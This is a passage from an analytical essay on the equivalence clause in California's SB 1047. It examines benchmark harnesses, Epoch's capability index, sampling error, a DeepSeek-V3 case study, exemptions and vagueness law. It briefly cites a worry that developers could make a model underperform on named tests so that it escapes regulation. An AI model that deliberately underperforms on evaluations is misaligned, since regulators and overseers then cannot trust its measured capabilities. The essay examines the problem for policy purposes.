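The largest differences come from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a test where models must figure out how unfamiliar games work. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter harness also cost less to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

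The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra appeared, many reports nevertheless compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges making the same mistake.

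A law could require the same harness for both models, but someone would still have to choose it. A typical team in 2024 had nothing like the Provider Adapter. If the developer tests its model in a 2024 harness, the score may be far below the performance customers get. If the developer uses a modern harness, it has to guess how a 2024 model would have performed with software that nobody designed for that model.

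Minor settings can also affect a score. Zhang, Da and colleagues raised the standard limit on answers from 256 to 1,000 tokens because the shorter limit cut off some models in the middle of their reasoning. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the test "Flawed", that it significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026. A forecast of S* based on results from before the upgrade could therefore be too low for comparison with a model tested afterwards.

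### Combining several tests

Suppose a developer has forecasts for the threshold model on three tests, and the law allows a margin of three points. All the numbers are invented.

| | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model (forecast) | 60 | 75 | 40 | 58.3 |
| Developer's model | 58 | 68 | 45 | 57.0 |

If matching the threshold model on any one test is enough, the law covers the developer's model, because it is close enough in science and better in programming. If the model has to match on every test, the law doesn't cover it, because it is seven points behind in mathematics. If the scores are averaged, the law covers it, because it is 1.3 points behind, which is close enough.

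Adding tests makes the "any test" rule stricter on developers and the "every test" rule more lenient. A model that is clearly worse than the threshold model might still have a 10% chance of scoring within the margin on each test by luck. Under the "any test" rule, with ten independent tests, it would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of counting as similar. Under the "every test" rule, a model that should count as similar and has a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all ten only 35% of the time. Results on real tests are correlated, so these effects would be smaller, but they wouldn't disappear.

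An average is more stable, but easy tests distort it. If a model is nine points behind on one hard test and level on two tests that both models have saturated, the average gap is three points, and the model counts as similar. A regulator could therefore bring more models under the law by adding easy tests, while a developer could try to avoid the law by leaving out easy tests and picking hard ones on which its model is weak.

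### One scale for models that took different tests

A fitted index avoids some of these problems by estimating how difficult each test is. The best documented is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would have been if every model had taken every test.

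The method assumes that each model has a single capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score follows an S-curve, like the one that converts loss into a score:

S = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. The capability estimate for a new model tested only on the second benchmark then takes that difficulty into account.

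Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model that scores 25% on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 140, and one that scores 59% on WeirdML has a capability of about 150, so the index can rank the second model above the first even though they have no test in common. In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, after adjusting for guessing and known errors.

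A single number can't describe every model well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate indices for particular fields. An equivalence clause about "general performance" would presumably use the general index and so wouldn't cover such a model.

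The choice of tests also still matters. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give it roughly double the weight. The index's composition changes too: Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, while the more recent Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 59. Because the computer fits everything together, new results can change the value of an old model that nobody has retested. Here are four models in two editions of the index, with Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals in brackets:

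| Model | Edition with models to December 2025 | Edition with models to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 119.1 (94.0 to 125.1) | 122.6 (117.3 to 125.6) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 127.7 (114.7 to 131.0) | 129.0 (124.7 to 130.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 153.3 (151.7 to 155.1) |

Between the earlier and later editions of Epoch AI's index, Llama 3 70B gained 3.4 points and GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro. These changes are well within the uncertainty intervals, so they don't discredit the index. But a law with a threshold score of 121 would have covered Llama 3 70B under one edition and not the other. The law would have to specify an edition, and would then not reflect any later corrections.

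Even in the later edition, the intervals are wide for drawing a legal line. The interval for Llama 3.1 405B spans 6.1 points. According to Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year, so the interval covers roughly a year of their progress. On ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with capability, a difference of 6.1 points in the middle of the range corresponds to about 31 percentage points of score, compared with about 12 on WeirdML.

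Two models have no interval because Epoch AI defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A legislator who drew the line at 130 to avoid uncertainty would still face it in every other model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The index can separate models that are far apart, such as Llama 2 70B, at 113.6, and GPT-4.5, at 137.6. For closer models, checking whether their intervals overlap is not enough, because the errors in the two models' values may be related. Epoch AI's software produces thousands of plausible sets of values, and a regulator could count how often one model has a higher value than another. A law could then cover a model if its value was higher than the threshold model's in, say, half of the sets. But a forecaster would still have to estimate the threshold model's value.

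### How close is "similar"?

Even on a single test, chance limits how small a margin makes sense. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Suppose a model would answer 56% of all questions of this kind correctly. The standard error of its score on these 198 is

√(0.56 × 0.44/198) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is about 7 points either way. The model could easily score 50% or 62%. To bring the range down to 3 points either way, a test would need about 1,050 questions, and for 1 point, about 9,500.

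This calculation treats the 198 questions as a sample of all the questions someone might have written. If a law made GPQA Diamond itself the standard, only the variation between a model's attempts would matter, and the developer could reduce it by averaging several runs.

Researchers can also reduce the error in comparing two existing models by giving both the same questions. Suppose that on a 200-question benchmark, only the first model gets 22 of the questions right, only the second gets 18 right, and they agree on the rest. The gap is four questions, or 2 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been 5 points. The threshold model can't take the test, so a developer applying an equivalence clause can't reduce the error this way and also has to account for the error in the forecast.

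Finding no significant difference between two models does not prove that they are similar, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose two models score 50% and 56% on separate sets of 198 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gap runs from about −4 to 16 points. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. But the results are also compatible with a gap of 15 points, which hardly anyone would call similar. With only 20 questions each, even a gap of 25 points would not be significant. If a law counted every such result as similarity, a less precise test would bring more models under the law.

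To show that a model is similar, a developer or regulator has to set the margin δ first and then rule out a shortfall larger than δ. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug regulators use it to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. It fits "similar or greater", since only a shortfall matters. Let σ be the standard error of the gap between S(m) and S*. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, there are three possible results:

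| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| S(m) − 1.645σ ≥ S* − δ | The model is similar or better |
| S(m) + 1.645σ < S* − δ | The model is worse |
| Anything else | The evidence doesn't settle it |

Suppose the forecast for the threshold model is 56% with a standard error of 5 points, an invented but fairly optimistic figure, and δ is 3 points. The developer's own score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the combined standard error is σ = √(5² + 3.5²) ≈ 6.1 points. The evidence shows that the developer's model is similar only if it scores at least 63%, and that it is worse only if it scores below 43%. Scores in between are inconclusive. Better testing would not help much, because the forecast's error would remain. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the inconclusive range would run from about 45% to 61%.

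The margin δ is a policy choice, and the same number of percentage points represents a different gap in capability depending on the scores. Under the ECI's formula, a drop from 56% to 53% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI is a loss of about 0.6 capability points, while a drop from 95% to 92% is a loss of about 2.4. Legislators could avoid this inconsistency by setting δ in capability points or in the compute needed to make up the difference.

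Model versions that people treat as the same product don't differ by a consistent amount, so they don't settle how wide the margin should be. The three versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2024 have ECI values within 0.6 points of each other, but Anthropic's two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, differ by 4.3 points.

### Whether a law should name its tests

The Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* defended SB 1047 for not naming any benchmarks, calling this "probably the only way to do this" because any single benchmark is too easy to fake. It noted that AI companies already compare their models on a series of benchmarks, and predicted that official guidance and, if necessary, judges would settle doubtful cases.

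There is evidence that developers tailor models to particular tests. Zhang, Da and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Those developers presumably wanted higher scores, whereas a developer trying to escape an equivalence clause would want lower ones. Heim and Koessler worry that developers could design a model to do badly on chosen tests, which would be easiest if the law named only one. "Commonly used" benchmarks give some protection because customers look at them too, so a developer that deliberately did badly on them would lose business.

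A named test can also turn out to be faulty. If legislators had named SWE-bench in April 2024, they would have chosen a version with flaws that led OpenAI to produce SWE-bench Verified that August. Even if they had waited for the improved version, they would have named a test that OpenAI abandoned 18 months after producing it.

If the law names the tests, a developer can run them and see the result. It can also use the same questions for the small models behind its forecast of S*. But the law would also need to specify the version, the harness, the number of attempts and how to treat models with several settings. The ECI, for example, uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, and a rule that used the default setting would give lower scores.

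Secret benchmarks pose a further difficulty because a developer can't check its own score without help from whoever holds the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues held back GSM1k at first to keep its problems out of training data, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. FrontierMath would also be an awkward choice because OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so one regulated company would know part of the test in advance.

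A combination would probably work better than either approach alone. A law could name several tests from around the reference year, fix their versions and harnesses, and let officials replace any that prove faulty. Officials could also keep a private set of similar questions to detect leaks, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did. These measures would make S(m) fairly easy to check, but developers would still have to forecast S* unless officials published a figure for it. If officials did, the clause would in practice set a fixed score, and developers would no longer need to consider the threshold model.

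## One model tested under different readings of the clause

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful test case for the April wording of SB 1047. Its training compute was far below the threshold, yet it matched many of the leading models of 2024. The test is hypothetical because the clause never became law.

### The model's training compute

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Only the 37 billion active parameters count in the 6ND formula. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

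C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. Even wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

The hardware figures support the estimate. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so the estimate implies that each of DeepSeek's H800 chips averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. Meta reported 380 to 430 trillion for Llama 3 on H100s, which are similar chips.

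The total leaves out the compute used to develop R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on answers from an internal version of R1, but that stage took only 5,000 chip-hours.

### The threshold model's score

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient starting point for estimating S*. It is a 2024 model, and its training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is fairly close to the threshold. Its reported score on GPQA is 51.1%. With Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the threshold model would score

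S* = 51.1 + 12 × log10(10^26 / (3.8 × 10^25)) ≈ 56.1%

The slope adds only 5 points here because the threshold is 2.6 times Llama's compute. Denain fitted the slope to models from several years, so it may be too steep for 2024 alone. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 46.7%. The gap between that score and the largest model's implies a lower slope, of 5.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a threshold score of 53.5%. But Meta also used its largest model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training, which would have narrowed that gap.

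It is unclear whether the starting score of 51.1% is for GPQA or GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA has 448 questions, and GPQA Diamond is a harder selection of 198. Meta labels the score only "GPQA", while DeepSeek lists the same 51.1% for Llama on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek also lists the same MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores for Llama as Meta does, so it may have copied Meta's figures.

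A single run on 198 questions can produce a score of 51.0% or 51.5%, but not 51.1%. On 448 questions, 229 correct answers give 51.1%. Meta may therefore have used the full set, although an average of several runs on the smaller set could also come to 51.1%. If Llama would have scored lower on the harder questions, the 56.1% estimate for the threshold model is too high.

### Before and after training

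Before training, the same line gives DeepSeek-V3 a score of 38.3%, 17.8 points below the threshold model. If we assume a margin of three points, as we do from here on, the clause would not cover DeepSeek-V3.

Both scores come from the same line, so the gap between them is 12 × log10(30.4), or 17.8 points, whether the line starts from Llama or another model. V3 would come within the margin only if the slope were as low as 2 points per tenfold increase in compute.

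DeepSeek reported that the finished V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond. This is 3.0 points above the threshold model, so the clause would cover V3 if the finished model's results determine coverage. By this line, V3 has an effective compute of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 50 times the compute DeepSeek used to train it.

On the middle reading of the clause, a developer forecasts its model's score from the whole plan, including data and methods. DeepSeek could have started from its previous model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which scored 41.3%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2, which is the same size as V2.5, used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If V2.5 used about the same amount, the increase in compute to V3 adds 6.2 points, and the forecast of 47.5% is still too low for the clause to apply.

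However, the plan might also have included training on R1's answers. When DeepSeek tried this with V2.5, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. A developer that had already run this experiment and expected the same gain on GPQA Diamond would have forecast 56.1%, level with the threshold model. DeepSeek published no GPQA result for the experiment, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests whether the law applies could depend on a developer's private trials.

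DeepSeek later raised the score much further without repeating the pre-training. It built the released version of R1 from V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a GPQA Diamond score of 71.5%. The gain over V3 is about what a tenfold increase in compute would bring. But the April bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (Wiener, Roth and Stern, 2024), might not have imposed its main pre-training duties on R1, because it exempted derivatives of other models from them and R1 is arguably a modified copy of V3.

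### Other choices of threshold model

If the clause refers to the best model that 10^26 FLOP could have produced in 2024, OpenAI's o1 is a possible stand-in. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's compute, so o1 cannot be placed on the line, but its score can serve directly as S*. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported 77.3% on GPQA Diamond in September, and OpenAI's December announcement for developers (2024) gave 75.7% for a newer version. DeepSeek-V3 is 16.6 points below the lower score, so the clause would not cover it.

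Better information about o1 would probably not change this verdict. If o1 took less than 10^26 FLOP, the best model at the threshold should have been at least as good. o1 also wasn't the strongest system of 2024. On December 20, OpenAI presented the unreleased o3 with a score of 87.7%, according to live notes by the blogger Simon Willison.

The verdict can change even if the clause refers to a typical model. Qwen2.5 72B is another 2024 model from a competent team. It scores 49.0% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's table, and its 18 trillion training tokens imply about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A line drawn from Qwen with the same slope reaches 62.3% at the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is then 3.2 points behind and misses the margin by 0.2 points.

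Qwen scored only 2 points lower than Llama with about a fifth of the compute, so extrapolating from Qwen gives a stronger threshold model. The extrapolation also covers a 13-fold increase in compute instead of a 2.6-fold one, so the result depends more on the slope. With the slope of 5.6 from Meta's models, the threshold score would be 55.3%, and the clause would cover DeepSeek-V3 again.

### Other benchmarks

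*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. It has 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. In DeepSeek's table, V3 answers 24.9% correctly, Llama 3.1 405B 17.1% and Qwen2.5 72B 9.1%.

A line through Qwen and Llama rises 11.6 points per tenfold increase in compute and puts the threshold model at 22.0%. This gives the same verdicts as GPQA Diamond with the Llama starting point. Based on compute alone, V3 would score about 5%, well below the threshold model, but it actually scores 2.9 points above the threshold model. However, two models from different developers are a weak basis for a slope.

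The result changes if GPT-4o represents the typical leading model of 2024. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on SimpleQA, 13.3 points higher than V3, but 49.9% on GPQA Diamond, 9.2 points lower. Judged against GPT-4o, V3 would count as equivalent in science but not in factual recall. DeepSeek attributes V3's weakness on SimpleQA to devoting more of the training data to Chinese knowledge. On a Chinese version of the test, V3 scored 64.8% and GPT-4o scored 59.3%. SB 1047's clause referred to "general performance" without specifying a language.

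SimpleQA scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, and GPT-4o declined 1%. GPT-4o led by 9.3 points in the share of all questions answered correctly, but by 3.4 points on a combined score that also includes accuracy on the questions a model attempts.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions had faulty answers or wording. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later reported incorrect answers, repetitive questions and an uneven choice of topics, and produced a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

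On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 73.3%, and the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, 0.79 in log-odds, puts the threshold model at 79.3%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9%, which is 3.4 points lower and just outside the margin for a match. V3 beats Llama on 21 of the 22 tests in DeepSeek's table, all except MMLU, but that isn't always enough to match a model with 2.6 times Llama's compute.

### Errors in the reported scores

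On GPQA Diamond, V3's 3-point lead over the threshold model is smaller than the sampling error. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for both V3's and Llama's scores, and 5.0 points for the difference if the errors are independent. The 90% range for V3's lead is therefore about −5 to 11 points. This doesn't show that V3 is worse, but V3 could still trail by more than three points, so the result can't establish that the models are similar.

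DeepSeek ran its smaller benchmarks several times, but repeating them doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions. Sampling error doesn't change the verdict based on compute alone, because that comparison doesn't use a score for V3 and Llama's score cancels out. Sampling error also doesn't close the gap to o1.

Differences between companies' tests could also account for a 3-point lead. DeepSeek reports 49.9% for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reports 50.6%, and Meta reports 53.6% on GPQA. The companies may have tested different versions of GPT-4o or used different sets of questions. OpenAI reports 42.6% on SimpleQA for the December version of o1, while DeepSeek lists 47.0%.

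Test conditions were more alike in some comparisons than in others. DeepSeek used prompts from simple-evals, OpenAI's public testing software, for both GPQA and SimpleQA, and Meta describes some of its tests as similar to simple-evals. But DeepSeek limited answers to 8,192 tokens, while OpenAI generally let o1 use the maximum amount of computation in its September tests. Developers also had a commercial interest in good results for their own models, and the main comparison uses figures the developers reported on both sides.

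### The verdicts compared

The table gives each score in percent and the gap in percentage points. The clause covers DeepSeek-V3 if it scores no more than three points below the threshold model or the model standing in for it.

| Reading or assumption | DeepSeek-V3 | Threshold model or stand-in | Gap | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, before training, from compute alone | 38.3 | 56.1 | −17.8 | No |
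| GPQA Diamond, before training, from V2.5's score | 47.5 | 56.1 | −8.6 | No |
| Same, plus the assumed gain from R1's answers | 56.1 | 56.1 | 0.0 | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond, after training, starting from Llama | 59.1 | 56.1 | +3.0 | Yes |
| Same, with sampling error | 59.1 | 56.1 | −5 to +11 | Unsettled |
| GPQA Diamond, after training, starting from Qwen | 59.1 | 62.3 | −3.2 | No |
| GPQA Diamond, after training, compared with o1 | 59.1 | 75.7 | −16.6 | No |
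| SimpleQA, after training, line through Qwen and Llama | 24.9 | 22.0 | +2.9 | Yes |
| SimpleQA, after training, compared with GPT-4o | 24.9 | 38.2 | −13.3 | No |
| MMLU-Pro, after training, starting from Llama | 75.9 | 79.3 | −3.4 | No |

The most important choice is whether coverage under the law depends on planned compute or on the finished model's score. On GPQA Diamond, this choice changes V3's score by 20.8 points. Replacing the typical threshold model with o1 changes the score V3 is compared with by almost as much, 19.6 points, and o3 would change it by 31.6. But the choice of threshold model matters for V3 only if V3's data, methods or results count. If compute alone decides, V3 stays outside the law whether the threshold model is typical or the best of its year.

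Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model with low scores, is a much easier case. It used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. It scored 32.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and 48.3% on MMLU-Pro. It is far below both a typical threshold model and o1, before and after training, and sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference. Only the weakest-model reading of the clause could cover it.

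Only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP have a clear status under every reading, because their developers would not have needed to compare them with a hypothetical model.

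## Whether a developer can know it is covered

Under the April text of SB 1047, a developer using less than 10^26 FLOP had to decide before training whether the law covered its model, by comparing two forecasts. How much this matters depends on what the developer could lose by being wrong.

### What a mistake would have cost

A developer that wrongly forecast that its model would fall outside the law could have committed several violations. It would have started training without the required precautions and probably missed later duties too. Under the California Legislature's April text, developers of covered models also had to test the finished model for hazardous capabilities, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, unless exempt, certify their compliance every year.

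The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, so these limits would be about $7 million and $21 million. DeepSeek-V3's training compute would cost about $2.3 million at the same prices, so the limit for a first violation would be about $230,000. Spending on data and trial runs would raise all these limits. But because the limits depended on cost, they were lowest for efficient models, which the equivalence clause was meant to catch.

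A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The developer could owe the civil penalty even without such harm or threat.

A developer that wrongly thought its model was covered would have paid for precautions it didn't have to take. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guessed that safety testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training a GPT-5-level model, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars. One percent of $300 million is $3 million, more than half the reported cost of renting chips to train DeepSeek-V3. If testing costs about the same for every model of similar ability, it is a minor expense for a large laboratory but a major one for a developer that can match the laboratory's model cheaply.

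### The limited duty exemption

The April text offered a way out. A developer could claim a limited duty exemption, which lifted most of the duties, if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Before training, it could do this by comparing its planned model m with another model r. The exemption was available if

S_i(m) < S_i(r) on every relevant benchmark i

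and m would have no greater general capability than r. The comparison model r had to be either a model outside the law that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had an exemption.

Unlike the threshold model, r exists, so the developer can test it and has to forecast only its own model's scores. But the exemption used the same benchmarks as the equivalence clause, so it was equally unclear which tests counted.

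A comparison with a model outside the law would have been little use to a developer whose model was covered because of its performance. Suppose a model is covered if its average benchmark score is at least 53. The developer's model then has a higher average than any model outside the law, so it can't score lower on every benchmark. The comparison could help only if a weak model was covered because of compute alone, for example because the developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it on poor data.

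Comparing a planned model with an exempt one was more promising. Once one developer had obtained an exemption by testing a finished model for hazardous capabilities, anyone planning a weaker model could have relied on the result. If the exempt model scored 66 in science and 80 in mathematics, a second developer expecting 58 and 71 could have claimed the exemption without working out whether the threshold model would have scored 55 or 62. Only the first developer to reach a given level of performance would therefore have faced the problem of estimating S*.

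A developer claiming the exemption had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Critics saw this as a threat to jail people for mistakes. Alexander replied that perjury means deliberately lying, and that as a doctor he certifies routine paperwork such as medical leave forms under the same penalty. A developer that honestly forecast 58 and got 67 would not have committed perjury. Legislators dropped the criminal penalties that August, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*.

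A developer that used the 30-day correction rule for good-faith errors would still count as compliant, as long as it stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

The rule applied only to errors "regarding a limited duty exemption", so it did not protect a developer that wrongly thought its model was not covered. That developer's best defence would have been the words "reasonably be expected" in the equivalence clause. If its low forecast was reasonable, the clause arguably never covered the model, so there was no error to correct. This argument works only if coverage depends on the forecast rather than on the finished model's score. It also doesn't help a developer whose forecast was honest but careless.

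Because the bill treated similar mistakes differently, a developer with a borderline model would have been safer assuming the model was covered and claiming any available exemption than deciding that the law didn't apply.

The exemption did not last much longer than the equivalence clause. In its June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption. *thoughts on sb 1047* argued that removing it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

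### What critics and supporters said

In a May 2024 letter, the trade association SIIA (2024) and its allies objected to the equivalence clause, complaining that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because small models can be more dangerous than large ones. The complaint about obsolescence is weak, since the clause was meant to keep coverage up to date as training methods improved. The complaint about small models is stronger, but it applies to any law that uses general performance or compute as a proxy for danger.

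The AI Alliance objected to the "undefined benchmarks" and also called it technically impracticable to decide before training whether a model qualified for the exemption. This overstated the burden, because the April text made that decision optional and a developer could still qualify by testing the model after training. The AI Alliance's claim that few models might ever qualify was more plausible. The developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities that outside experts could add by fine-tuning, and the limits of fine-tuning are hard to predict.

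Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the clause anticompetitive. He said it was meant to stop a developer that matched the big laboratories with a smaller model from having lower compliance costs. But there is an obvious safety reason to treat the two alike, because a model's dangers depend on what it can do, not on what it cost to train. Chilson's argument is stronger on the clause's effect than on its purpose, because fixed compliance costs are larger relative to the cost of a cheap model.

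Alexander, relying partly on Mowshowitz's reading of the bill, thought critics were asking for more precision than laws normally provide: "This is how every law works." He expected official guidance and judges to settle doubtful cases, but conceded that the same bill could turn out excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it.

A new Frontier Model Division would have had until July 1, 2026, to issue the guidance on the "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding coverage. A California law passed in 2024 would normally take effect on January 1, 2025, so developers might have spent 18 months without any guidance. The division would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already found to be hazardous or safe, as well as any similar federal thresholds. It could have published a score for the threshold model, but the text did not require it to. Judges would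 have considered coverage even later, after the developer had trained its model and the attorney general had sued.

Some of the criticism continued after the Assembly deleted the clause. THE Journal was still quoting the objection to "undefined benchmarks" in August 2024, more than two months later. When Governor Newsom was considering his veto, the AI Alliance said that its concerns from May remained, but those it listed were about open-source development and competition.

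Opponents also found uncertainty in the $100 million condition that replaced the clause. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that the cost of a training run is not always easy to determine. A second R Street letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, complained of "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope". Some opponents would evidently have called almost any definition uncertain. That doesn't answer their criticism of the equivalence clause, but it suggests that removing the clause would not have satisfied them.

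### Vagueness and hypothetical comparisons in court

No American court has ruled on an equivalence clause, so case law applies only by analogy. Courts can strike down a law under the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it is too vague to give fair notice of what it covers, or so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The most worrying precedent for the clause is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegal gun possession on anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done, estimate how dangerous that case was, and decide whether it was dangerous enough. The Supreme Court held that the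 uncertainty about how to estimate the danger, combined with the uncertainty about how much was enough, made the provision unconstitutionally vague.

SB 1047's clause has the same structure. The threshold model is an imagined ordinary case, and "similar" doesn't specify how close to it a model has to be. The Court saw no general problem with laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Using the finished model's score would bring the clause closer to such laws because S(m) would be measured, but S* would still be imagined.

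*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning beyond criminal sentencing. The government wanted to deport a lawful permanent resident with two California burglary convictions, using a definition that again required judges to imagine the ordinary case of a crime. Deportation is formally a civil matter, but the Court applied its strict standard because the consequences are so severe. SB 1047's defenders therefore could not have relied on its penalties being civil, though a fine based on a percentage of development costs is much less severe than deportation.

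*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is much more favorable to the clause. An Illinois village required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop challenged the rule before the village had enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, holding that economic regulation is subject to a less strict vagueness test, partly because businesses can be expected to read the relevant law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil and when a law punishes only people who know what they are doing.

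Most of this applies to SB 1047. The affected companies would have been sophisticated, the penalties for getting coverage wrong were civil, and the state planned to publish guidance. The judges in *Johnson* also had no agreed method for describing an ordinary crime and had tried for years without reaching consistent results, whereas developers can at least estimate the threshold model's score from data, even if the error is several points.

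A court would therefore probably have refused to strike down the whole clause before anyone had enforced it. A developer fined for a model near the threshold would have had a better case. It could have argued that whether the clause covers a model like DeepSeek-V3 depends on how it is read, and that nobody had published which reading was correct. Even if the developer had won, the 10^26 test would still have applied, because the April text required courts to keep the remaining provisions if they struck one down.

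Courts can work with a hypothetical comparison, as they do in patent cases. When someone infringes a patent, the owner is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty. Courts often calculate it by asking what the two sides would have agreed if they had negotiated just before the infringement began, a method associated with *Georgia-Pacific v. United States Plywood* (1970). Experts estimate the outcome from real licences for similar inventions. Courts reject estimates that aren't tied to the facts of the case. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), for example, a federal appeals court threw out a rule of thumb that gave the patent owner 25% of the expected profits. A court applying an equivalence clause could similarly have required forecasts to be based on comparable 2024 models.

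The comparison is limited because the hypothetical negotiation determines how much an infringer owes, not whether it infringed. If the experts are somewhat wrong, the infringer pays somewhat too much or too little. Under an equivalence clause, a small error can change whether the law applies. The estimate in a patent case also comes at the end, after both sides have had time to collect evidence, whereas SB 1047 required the developer to make its estimate before training and act on it.

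### What a compute rule leaves uncertain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and drops the comparison with a hypothetical model. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, under the rule quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a run for which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

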